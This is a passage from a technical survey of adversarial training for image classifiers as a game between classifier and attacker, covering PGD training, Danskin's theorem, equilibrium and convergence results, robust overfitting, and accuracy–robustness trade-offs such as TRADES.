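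Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to training with the wrong loss for the attacker. Their results fit that explanation, but they come from one network design and one data set, and the stronger search may itself account for them. The explanation can be tested on two-class problems, where a perfect cross-entropy attack and a perfect margin attack find the same points, so a mismatch between the losses could not cause robust overfitting. If PGD training overfits in the same way on these problems, something else must contribute to it.

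## Does adversarial training reach the equilibrium?

When the classifier leads, the game has an equilibrium if the network has a fixed structure, bounded parameters and a continuous loss, but adversarial training may not reach it. The attack used in training searches for the worst perturbation and can miss it. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and can stop well above the lowest adversarial loss. Training also uses a finite sample, so a network that is optimal for the training images may still do badly on new ones.

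### One step of training

Each step begins with a small batch of $b$ training images. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the program runs the PGD attack from a random point $x^0$ in the cube around $x$, repeating

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x^k), y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathbf{L}$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of the image, and each step moves every entry by $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss. If an entry leaves its permitted interval, $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest end. A common choice at radius 8/255 is ten steps of 2/255, which total 20/255, more than the full width of the interval.

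The program then holds the altered images $\widehat{x}_1, \dots, \widehat{x}_b$ fixed and moves the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ against the average gradient:

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \frac{\alpha}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_\Theta \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\widehat{x}_i), y_i).$$

Adversarial training computes a new attack for each batch, using the current parameters. Within one update, however, it holds the attack constant, even though a different $\Theta$ would have led to a different attack.

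### Danskin's theorem

A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. For one labelled image, let $r(\Theta)$ be the largest loss in the cube and $S(\Theta)$ the set of points where the loss is that large. If the loss has a continuous gradient in $\Theta$, then moving the parameters in a direction $\gamma$ changes $r$ at the rate

$$D_\gamma r(\Theta) = \max_{\overline{x} \in S(\Theta)}\ \gamma \cdot \nabla_\Theta \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x}), y).$$

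If there is a single worst point, the gradient of $r$ is the gradient of the loss at that point. If that gradient is nonzero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss. If several points tie, a direction lowers $r$ only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

Mądry and colleagues made a stronger claim in a corollary, that the gradient at any one of the worst points gives a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample and showed that updating with such a gradient can raise the adversarial loss at any learning rate.

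A linear classifier shows why. Let $f(x) = Wx + B$ be the difference between two logits, with the first class correct, so that the margin loss is $-f(x)$. Suppose the attacker can move the input anywhere between −2 and 1, and training has reached $W = B = 0$. Every input then has a loss of 0, so every perturbation maximizes the loss. If the attacker's search returns −2, the gradient with respect to $(W,B)$ is $(2,-1)$, and a step of size $\alpha$ changes the parameters to $(-2\alpha, \alpha)$. The loss at −2 falls to $-5\alpha$, but the loss at 1 rises to $\alpha$, so the worst-case loss increases however small $\alpha$ is. It would also increase if the search returned 1, although raising $B$ alone would reduce it.

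Exact ties like this are rare, but near-ties can cause the same problem. With $W = 0.01$ and $B = 0$, the only worst point is −2, and the worst-case loss is 0.02. A step with $\alpha = 0.001$ lowers it to 0.015, as Danskin's theorem implies, but a step with $\alpha = 0.1$ raises it to 0.09. Volkan Cevher, a co-author of the paper by Robey and colleagues, reports in slides for a talk on it that searches from different starting points on the same image end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. This does not prove an exact tie, but it suggests that several strong attacks often exist at once in real training.

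Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, collects several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as combining the gradients at these examples, with weights chosen to approximate the steepest descent. In the linear example, one third of the gradient at −2 plus two thirds of the gradient at 1 is $(0,-1)$, so the update raises only $B$.

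On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales its inputs using averages over the batch). PGD still did better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which they say current theory can't explain. Correcting the flaw in the corollary has therefore not displaced PGD.

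### When the search misses the worst point

Danskin's theorem requires an exact maximiser, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, though the method seems to work well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal point is zero, so training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall. This can happen with the hinge loss: if the search returns a point with a large margin and misses an adversarial example elsewhere in the cube, the network learns nothing from that image.

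Mądry and colleagues answer this with a more modest argument, which applies Danskin's theorem to a smaller region. If the search ends at a local peak, they choose a region in which that peak is the maximum, and the update then makes progress against attacks there. If the peak is an adversarial example, training at least reduces a loss that a real attacker could cause. This explains why approximate attacks are useful for training, but the guarantee does not extend to the rest of the cube.

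### What happens if each player replies in full

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study training in which each round computes the best attack on the current classifier, then the best classifier parameters against that fixed attack. They prove that this procedure can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier.

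In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Given the label, the entries of $x$, called features, are independent, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. It is a non-robust feature if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it. The payoff is the expected hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot(x + \delta(x,y)))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

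If a feature with $\mu_i = 0.01$ has a positive weight and the attack radius is 0.02, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.02 against the label, and its mean for label $+1$ becomes −0.01. The altered feature is negatively correlated with the label, so the classifier's best response gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature by 0.02 in the other direction, its mean becomes 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same strict sign for two rounds in a row.

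This would be harmless if the weights shrank to zero. In a second model, one robust feature equals the label with probability $p$, and many non-robust features each contain a little information about the label. The weights do not converge if the radius is more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature and both the number of those features and the penalty $\lambda$ are large enough.

The same game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full radius and each non-robust feature by its mean, so the non-robust features have mean zero under either label. The classifier therefore gives them zero weight. The attacker can't gain by switching, since changing a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the loss. Every equilibrium has this classifier.

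The equilibrium depends on how the attacker chooses among equally good attacks. An attacker that left the non-robust features alone would do just as much damage to the equilibrium classifier, but the classifier would then want to use those features. A Stackelberg solution avoids this difficulty because the leader cannot change its network afterwards. To compute that solution, Balcan and colleagues substitute the worst perturbation, $-y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, into the loss and minimise

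$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

They call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it also gives non-robust features zero weight. The order of moves does not affect the best classifier in this game, so the cycling comes entirely from how the players search for it.

Their synthetic test used about 2,000 features and a perturbation radius of 0.02. One feature predicted the label correctly 70% of the time, and the rest had a mean and standard deviation of 0.01. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy, while the optimal version reached 70% on both. They also trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, with a radius of 64/255. After ten rounds, adversarial accuracy was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the optimal version. The weights moved almost three times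 as far between rounds in alternating training as in the optimal version.

These results are weaker evidence against the training that engineers use, which makes one small parameter update per attack instead of solving for the best reply. The MNIST classifiers took five gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar adversarial accuracy, but the alternating method's accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. The methods agree at one step because, at the current weights, the gradient of the loss on the attacked data equals the gradient of the optimal objective unless a weight is exactly zero. For linear classifiers, the harm comes from training too long against an outdated attack.

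### Solutions that are only locally best

Gradient descent can get stuck even with perfect attacks and small steps, because the adversarial loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters. Researchers also study what kind of local solution an algorithm can reach. In a local Nash equilibrium, neither player gains from a small change if the other does not change. This is the wrong test for a classifier that moves first, because the attacker will respond to its change.

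Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local version of the Stackelberg solution instead. A pair $(\Theta^*, A^*)$ is a local minimax point if, for every sufficiently small distance $t$ and all $\Theta$ and $A$ within $t$ of the pair,

$$\varphi(\Theta^*, A) \le \varphi(\Theta^*, A^*) \le \max_{\|A' - A^*\| \le h(t)} \varphi(\Theta, A'),$$

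where $h(t)$ goes to zero with $t$. The attacker has no better attack nearby, and if the classifier moves a little, the attacker can adjust a little and do at least as much damage as before.

Suppose both strategies are single numbers and the payoff is $\varphi(\theta, a) = 4\theta a - \theta^2 - a^2$, which the classifier minimizes and the attacker maximizes. The attacker's best reply to $\theta$ is $a = 2\theta$, which gives a payoff of $3\theta^2$, so a classifier that moves first does best at $\theta = 0$. The pair $(0,0)$ is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with $a$ fixed at 0 the payoff is $-\theta^2$, and the classifier can lower it by moving away from 0. The pair is a local minimax point, because if the classifier does move, the attacker can reply with $a = 2\theta$ and raise the payoff above 0.

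Whether training finds this point depends on the players' relative speeds. If both continuously follow their own gradients, with the attacker moving $k$ times as fast, they converge to $(0,0)$ when $k > 1$ and spiral away from it when $k < 1$. Jin and colleagues show more generally that, as $k$ grows without limit, the stable end points of such play are local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. Adversarial training has a similar imbalance because it takes many attack steps for each parameter update.

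Another approach, which Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020) develop in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, makes the leader's update account for how the follower's answer will change. For the two-number game, the leader uses

$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial\theta\,\partial a}\Big(\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial a^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial a}.$$

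At $\theta = 1$ and $a = 0$, the ordinary gradient is −2, so the classifier would increase $\theta$, which is the wrong direction. The correction adds 8, making the gradient 6, which is the slope of $3\theta^2$ at that point, and the classifier decreases $\theta$.

If the attacker has already found its best reply in this game, $\partial\varphi/\partial a$ is zero and the correction disappears, as Danskin's theorem implies. Differentiating through the follower's reply therefore helps when the attack is unfinished or the players have different payoffs. It is less promising for adversarial training under the maximum norm, because the best attack there often moves an input entry by the full radius and stays the same when the parameters change slightly. The margin loss of a ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the second derivative that the formula has to invert is zero on each piece.

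Stronger convergence results exist for special games. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability when both players control sufficiently wide two-layer networks with random starting weights. The payoff must be convex in one network's output and concave in the other's, but it need not be convex or concave in their parameters. Adversarial training meets the convexity condition because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, but there is no reason to expect a deep classifier's loss to be concave in the attacked image.

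### How hard is it to fit the training data?

Replacing gradient descent with a better algorithm may not always avoid local solutions. *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* shows that robust memorisation is NP-hard for certain networks. Robust memorisation means correctly labelling every point within the attack radius of every training image. No known algorithm does this quickly on every data set, so the difficulty does not come only from gradient descent. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary photographs may be easier.

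Larger networks can make the problem easy. The same abstract reports a polynomial-time method for building a network that robustly memorises any data set of $N$ inputs with $n$ entries each, using a number of parameters proportional to $Nn$. The method requires that the attack regions of differently labelled inputs don't overlap, since no network could protect both inputs if they did. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $Nn$ is about 154 million.

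When the payoff counts errors, such a network is an exact Stackelberg solution of the game on the training sample, because no network can exceed 100% accuracy. But robust memorisation does not determine how the network labels photographs outside the sample, so an algorithm could close the optimisation gap completely and still produce a poor classifier.

### Robust overfitting

As adversarial training brings a network closer to the optimum on its training images, the network can become less robust on new ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Its accuracy on test images under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 52.9%, then fell to 45.2% by the end of training.

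In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. The non-zero-sum training of Robey and colleagues is meant to prevent this. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found the effect much less pronounced at the smallest radius. A shortage of data may be part of the cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites results that robust learning can require many more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

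An engineer who uses early stopping keeps the version of the model that did best on validation images, and so deliberately stops short of the equilibrium on the sample. Liu and colleagues report that Rice, Wong and Kolter, who drew attention to the problem in 2020, found that common remedies such as data augmentation did no better than early stopping.

### An attacker who can also change the sample

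Liu and colleagues, whose group includes Xiao-Shan Gao, build the sampling error into the game. Their attacker chooses a whole data distribution in two stages. Starting from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}_N$, it first moves the images to obtain $\mathcal{D}''$, then changes how likely they are to obtain $\mathcal{D}'$. The permitted distributions are

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{D}_N) = \{\mathcal{D}' : W(\mathcal{D}_N, \mathcal{D}'') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}'', \mathcal{D}') \le \gamma \text{ for some } \mathcal{D}''\}.$$

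In the version used for training, the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance one must move the data to turn one distribution into another. Because the limit applies to the average, the attacker can move some images further than $\varepsilon$ if it moves others less. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL limits how much the attacker can reweight the images. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a batch of only two images, the attacker could raise the weight of the image with the higher loss from 0.5 to about 0.71. If the losses were 2 and 1, the weighted average would rise from 1.5 to 1.71.

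The reweighting stands in for the difference between the sample and the true distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a slightly larger movement budget $\varepsilon + \sigma$, the highest loss over the permitted distributions is an upper bound on the true adversarial loss of every network at once, with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\gamma N}\Big(\frac{4}{\rho}\Big)^{m}.$$

Here $\rho$ shrinks with $\sigma$, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\rho$ needed to cover the space of possible data. The guarantee is vacuous unless $\gamma$ exceeds $m\ln(4/\rho)/N$. Liu and colleagues argue that this condition is easier to meet than it looks, because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 effective dimensions. Even 26 seems far too many, since covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 with maximum-norm balls of radius 1/4 takes $2^{26}$ balls, about 67 million. With $N = 50{,}000$ images,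 $\gamma$ would have to exceed 3,700, but their experiments use 0.1.

Their existence results follow the same pattern as those for fixed structures. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is non-negative, suitably continuous and does not grow too fast with the data. For a Nash equilibrium, they also assume that the parameter set is convex and that the loss is convex in the parameters. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the result does not settle whether pure Nash equilibria exist for deep networks.

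The training algorithm approximates the game. It attacks each image with a penalty on distance instead of a strict limit, gives more weight to images with high losses, and then updates the network. Liu and colleagues compared it with PGD training, with a method that uses only the Wasserstein part, and with an earlier method by Bennouna and colleagues that combines KL with a different distance. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs, using the ten-step PGD attack for testing.

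| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 under attack, best | CIFAR-10 under attack, last | CIFAR-100 under attack, best | CIFAR-100 under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 | 29.37 | 21.87 |
| Wasserstein only | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 | 29.35 | 22.07 |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 83.95 | 51.23 | 47.32 | 28.35 | 21.15 |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 | 28.95 | 23.09 |

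The new method's final model outperforms those of the other methods on both data sets, and on CIFAR-10 the gap between its best and final models is 3.4 points, down from 7.8. It also does better under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, with 44.06% against 41.62% for PGD training. A larger $\gamma$ reduces overfitting further but lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 84.8% at $\gamma = 0$ to 80.4% at $\gamma = 0.2$.

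Ordinary PGD training with early stopping still produces the most robust single network. Its best version is about one percentage point more accurate under attack than the best version from the new method, and on a larger network the difference is 1.8 points. Liu and colleagues chose each best version by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the results for all four methods.

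## What does the game prove about robustness and clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually costs clean accuracy, about eight points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. An engineer who wants some of that accuracy back can add the loss on unaltered images to the payoff of the game. Gao and colleagues study the payoff

$$\varphi_t(\Theta, A) = \varphi(\Theta, A) + \lambda R_0(\Theta), \qquad R_0(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x), y)\big],$$

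where $R_0$ is the clean loss and $\lambda > 0$ sets its weight. The attacker can't change $R_0$, so the best attack on each network stays the same. If $R(\Theta)$ is again the adversarial loss, a classifier that moves first should now minimise $R(\Theta) + \lambda R_0(\Theta)$.

Let $\Theta_s$ minimise $R$ alone and let $\Theta_t$ minimise the weighted sum. By Proposition 5.3 of Gao and colleagues, $\Theta_t$ has an adversarial loss at least as high as that of $\Theta_s$ and a clean loss at most as high. The proof takes two inequalities, one for each network's claim to be the best:

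$$
\begin{aligned}
R(\Theta_s) &\le R(\Theta_t), \\
R(\Theta_t) + \lambda R_0(\Theta_t) &\le R(\Theta_s) + \lambda R_0(\Theta_s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first inequality is half of the result. Adding the two inequalities cancels the adversarial losses and leaves $\lambda R_0(\Theta_t) \le \lambda R_0(\Theta_s)$, which is the other half.

This proof doesn't depend on networks or attacks. By the same reasoning, someone who looks for the lowest rent and then starts to care about the commute as well will not end up with a lower rent or a longer commute. Gao and colleagues point out that their result holds for any data set, whereas an earlier trade-off theorem needed a specially designed one. The result is so general because it is weak enough to allow both inequalities to be equalities. This happens in the earlier counterexample with inputs at 0.75 and 0.25, where the network $2x + 2$ has both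 the lowest adversarial margin loss and the lowest clean margin loss, so no value of $\lambda$ changes either one. The proposition therefore leaves open whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy at all.

It also concerns losses, and a lower clean loss does not guarantee a higher clean accuracy. The proposition does have a clause on adversarial accuracy, that $\Theta_s$ does at least as well as $\Theta_t$, but this rests on Theorem 4.4, which is false as stated. The clause fails too. Suppose each input has two entries, and the difference between the two logits is $f(x) = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2 + B$, with all three coefficients between −2 and 2. With probability 0.4 the input is $(0.75, 0.75)$ and has label 1, and with probability 0.6 it is $(0.35, 0.35)$ and has label 2. At an attack radius of 0.1, the margin losses are

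$$R_0 = -0.09\,(W_1 + W_2) + 0.2B, \qquad R = R_0 + 0.1\,(|W_1| + |W_2|).$$

In $R$, the harm from the attack slightly outweighs the benefit of the weights, so the best network sets both weights to zero and always outputs 2. With $\lambda = 1$, nonzero weights do better than zero weights.

| Payoff minimised | $f(x)$ | Adversarial loss | Clean loss | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
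| $R$ | $-2$ | −0.40 | −0.40 | 60% | 60% |
| $R + R_0$ | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ | −0.36 | −0.76 | 100% | 100% |

The two losses move as the proposition requires, yet adding the clean loss raises both accuracies.

### Choosing among four networks

Suppose an engineer can choose among four networks with the losses below. The last three columns give $R + \lambda R_0$.

| Network | Adversarial loss | Clean loss | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
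|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.42 | 1.45 | 1.66 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

Network 1 is best at $\lambda = 0$, network 2 at 0.5 and network 4 at 3. The best network changes at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 2.5, and each change raises the adversarial loss and lowers the clean loss, in line with the proposition.

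No value of $\lambda$ selects network 3, although no other network beats it on both losses. Its weighted loss is lower than network 2's only when $\lambda$ is above 4.375, and lower than network 4's only when $\lambda$ is below 1.25. On a graph of the two losses, network 3 lies above the straight line from network 2 to network 4, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line. An engineer who needs a clean loss of at most 0.45 and wants the lowest adversarial loss should still choose network 3, but would have to impose the limit directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to find it.

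A randomised classifier can reach the line. If it uses network 2 with probability 0.3 and network 4 with probability 0.7, its clean loss is 0.36, and its adversarial loss is at most 1.45 even when the attacker sees which network was drawn. Its clean loss is lower than network 3's, and its adversarial loss is no higher.

Gao and colleagues present the weighted sum as a practical substitute for a stricter problem, in which the engineer first finds all the networks with the lowest adversarial loss and then picks the one among them with the lowest clean loss. In the table, only network 1 has the lowest adversarial loss, so the engineer has no choice. When the payoff counts errors, the engineer has more networks to choose from, since many can make the same number of errors.

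### Improving clean accuracy at maximal robustness

Let $\Theta^*$ be a network with the highest adversarial accuracy on a finite sample among networks with the same structure. Gao and colleagues state in Proposition 5.1 that every network within some distance $\nu > 0$ of $\Theta^*$ has the same adversarial accuracy as $\Theta^*$.

Let $t_i(\Theta)$ again be the largest margin loss that the attacker can cause at input $i$. If $\Theta^*$ protects that input, $t_i(\Theta^*)$ is strictly negative. The sample is finite, so there is a smallest margin $\mu > 0$ with $t_i(\Theta^*) \le -\mu$ at every protected input. By the Lipschitz bound used to prove that a best network exists, moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes each $t_i$ by at most $\Psi\Delta d$. If the parameters move by less than $\nu = \mu/(\Psi\Delta)$, every protected input therefore stays protected and adversarial accuracy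 cannot fall. It also cannot rise, because $\Theta^*$ already maximizes it.

To track the unprotected inputs as well, the published proof assumes that the parameters of a trained network are "random values". This rules out an exact tie, $t_i(\Theta^*) = 0$, which a tiny change of parameters might break in either direction. The assumption is unnecessary, because if breaking a tie protected another input without losing any already protected, adversarial accuracy would exceed its maximum.

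The proposition does not show that Gao and colleagues are right to conclude that there is room to increase clean accuracy at maximal adversarial accuracy, though they may be. An unaltered image that the network gets clearly wrong also stays wrong if the parameters move only slightly, so increasing clean accuracy requires a larger move, which may exceed $\nu$.

For example, suppose the inputs 0.30 and 0.35 have label 2, the inputs 0.50 and 0.80 have label 1, and the attack radius is 0.1. The classifier answers 1 above a threshold. Protecting the input at 0.35 requires a threshold above 0.45, and protecting the one at 0.50 requires a threshold below 0.4, so no threshold protects all four. Every threshold between 0.45 and 0.7 protects the other three, which gives the maximum robust accuracy of 75%. A threshold of 0.6 also has a clean accuracy of 75%, because it mislabels the input at 0.50, whereas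 a threshold of 0.48 labels all four unaltered inputs correctly. The engineer can therefore improve clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy, but only by moving the threshold from 0.6 to below 0.5. If the input at 0.50 were missing, a threshold of 0.6 would already label every unaltered input correctly, so moving it could not improve clean accuracy.

### Retraining on unaltered images

Gao and colleagues tried this on their two small CIFAR-10 networks, which have three and four hidden layers. They first trained each network adversarially on the margin loss, then retrained it on the clean loss, allowing the parameters to change by at most 1, 2 or 3%.

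| Largest change | 3 layers, clean | 3 layers, under attack | 4 layers, clean | 4 layers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.72% | 29.02% | 72.16% | 40.08% |
| 1% | 46.76% | 29.00% | 75.28% | 40.08% |
| 2% | 46.81% | 28.98% | 75.34% | 40.04% |
| 3% | 46.83% | 28.96% | 75.41% | 40.06% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the smaller network and 3.3 for the larger one, and almost all of the gain came with the first 1%. Adversarial accuracy changed by at most 0.06 points, or 30 images out of 50,000.

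That number of images is the size of the training set, not the test set, which is a reason for caution. The original table gives accuracies to three decimals, such as 45.718%, which is possible with 50,000 images but not with the 10,000 test images. The gains were therefore probably measured on images the networks had already seen, and might be smaller on new ones. Gao and colleagues call the adversarial accuracy "maximal", but 29% and 40% are only what training reached. They also don't name the attack used to measure these figures. If it was weak, retraining could have made the networks less robust without this appearing in the table.

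In a later experiment, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, retrain only the layer that seems to matter least for robustness. To find it, they change the weights of one layer at a time, by up to 10% of their overall size, in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked images. In an 18-layer network, the worst such change to one layer lowered accuracy under attack by 2.9 points, while the worst change to another lowered it by 53 points. They then retrain the least sensitive layer on unaltered images for ten passes. Finally, they take a weighted average of the old and new weights, choosing the mix that gives the best clean accuracy while leaving accuracy under attack practically unchanged.

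They measured the results on CIFAR-10 test images, using a ten-step PGD attack at radius 8/255 and averaging over three training runs.

| 18-layer network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| After adversarial training | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| One insensitive layer retrained | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| All layers retrained | 83.56% | 52.66% |

So an adversarially trained network can gain two percentage points of clean accuracy without a measurable loss of robustness, at least under this attack. Retraining every layer raised clean accuracy hardly any further and lowered accuracy under attack by a point. The gain was smaller for a wide 34-layer network, whose clean accuracy rose from 87.41% to 87.89%. Zhu and colleagues chose which saved version of each network to report by its accuracy on the test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they are, and ten steps of PGD are a fairly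 weak test of robustness. Their figures are still better evidence than those of Gao and colleagues that adversarial training stops at networks whose clean accuracy could rise somewhat without a loss of robustness.

### TRADES

The best-known method for setting the balance during training is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built on a simple identity:

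$$\text{error under attack} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but that the attacker can push across the boundary between two labels. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under their hardest attack, so most of its errors under attack are on images it would otherwise label correctly.

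TRADES gives each part its own surrogate:

$$\min_\Theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\overline{x}\in\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)} \mathbf{L}\big(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x), \mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second compares the network's output on the altered image with its own output on the original, instead of with the label. The attacker looks for the altered image on which the network changes its mind the most. Zhang and colleagues start this search from a slightly noisy copy, because at the original image itself the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero. A higher $\beta$ favours robustness, so it works in the opposite direction to the $\lambda$ of Gao and colleagues. (Zhang and colleagues write $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.)

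For two classes they justify the two terms with a bound. Let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign decides the label, and let $\phi(s) = \max(0, 1 - s)$ be the hinge loss. Then

$$\text{error under attack} - \text{lowest possible clean error} \ \le\ \text{excess hinge loss} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\overline{x}}\, \phi\big(\beta f(x) f(\overline{x})\big)\Big],$$

where the excess is the amount by which the clean hinge loss exceeds its lowest possible value. If the attacker can push $x$ across the boundary, $f(x)$ and $f(\overline{x})$ have opposite signs and the hinge loss of their product is at least 1. The last term therefore counts every such input at least once, whatever the value of $\beta$. As with the bounds based on cross-entropy, minimising the right-hand side does not guarantee the lowest error under attack.

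Zhang and colleagues show the conflict between the two terms with a toy example. The input is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between bands of width $\varepsilon$. The classifier that follows the bands makes no errors on clean inputs, but the attacker can always reach a neighbouring band, so its error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The minimizer of the TRADES objective approaches the first classifier as $\beta$ goes to zero and the constant one as $\beta$ grows.

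The two-inequality proof also applies here, because the objective is again a weighted sum. With exact minimisation, raising $\beta$ cannot increase the boundary term or decrease the clean loss. The proof does not extend to accuracies, but on CIFAR-10 every increase in $\beta$ lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack. The table shows some of the results for an 18-layer network at radius 0.031 under 20-step PGD.

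| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Early gains in robustness sacrifice less clean accuracy per point than later ones. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy under attack by 11.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 0.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST at radius 0.1, raising $\beta$ across its full range increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

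With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. TRADES had no such lead in later tests by Zhu and colleagues. With an 18-layer network, it scored 81.54% clean and 53.31% under attack, while ordinary adversarial training scored 81.46% and 53.63%. Zhu and colleagues kept the version of each network that was most robust on the test images, and this form of early stopping may have removed much of the difference.

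Because the second term ignores the label, it also makes the network's answers more stable on images the network gets wrong. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a problem that a successor called MART addresses by treating misclassified images separately. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MART reached 56.90% accuracy under attack but only 76.77% on clean images, so it mostly changed the balance between the two.

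### When most inputs are harmless

If the attacker controls only some of the inputs, the weight $\lambda$ can be read as the ratio of clean inputs to attacked ones. When a share $\rho$ of inputs is attacked, the average loss is $\rho R + (1-\rho)R_0$, and dividing by $\rho$ gives the payoff of Gao and colleagues with $\lambda = (1-\rho)/\rho$. In the four-network example, $\lambda = 3$ is the right weight when a quarter of inputs are attacked. The "small" $\lambda$ that Gao and colleagues recommend would suit a system where nearly every input comes from an attacker.

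Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, turn this share into a strategy. The defender has an accurate network and a robust one, and the attacker decides whether to attack. The two sides move simultaneously and have separate payoffs. The attacker can alter at most a share $r_{\max}$ of the inputs. Each attempt has a cost $c$, a success brings a reward $g$, and a failure brings a penalty $h$. Attacking therefore pays if the success rate exceeds

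$$\mu = \frac{c + h}{g + h}.$$

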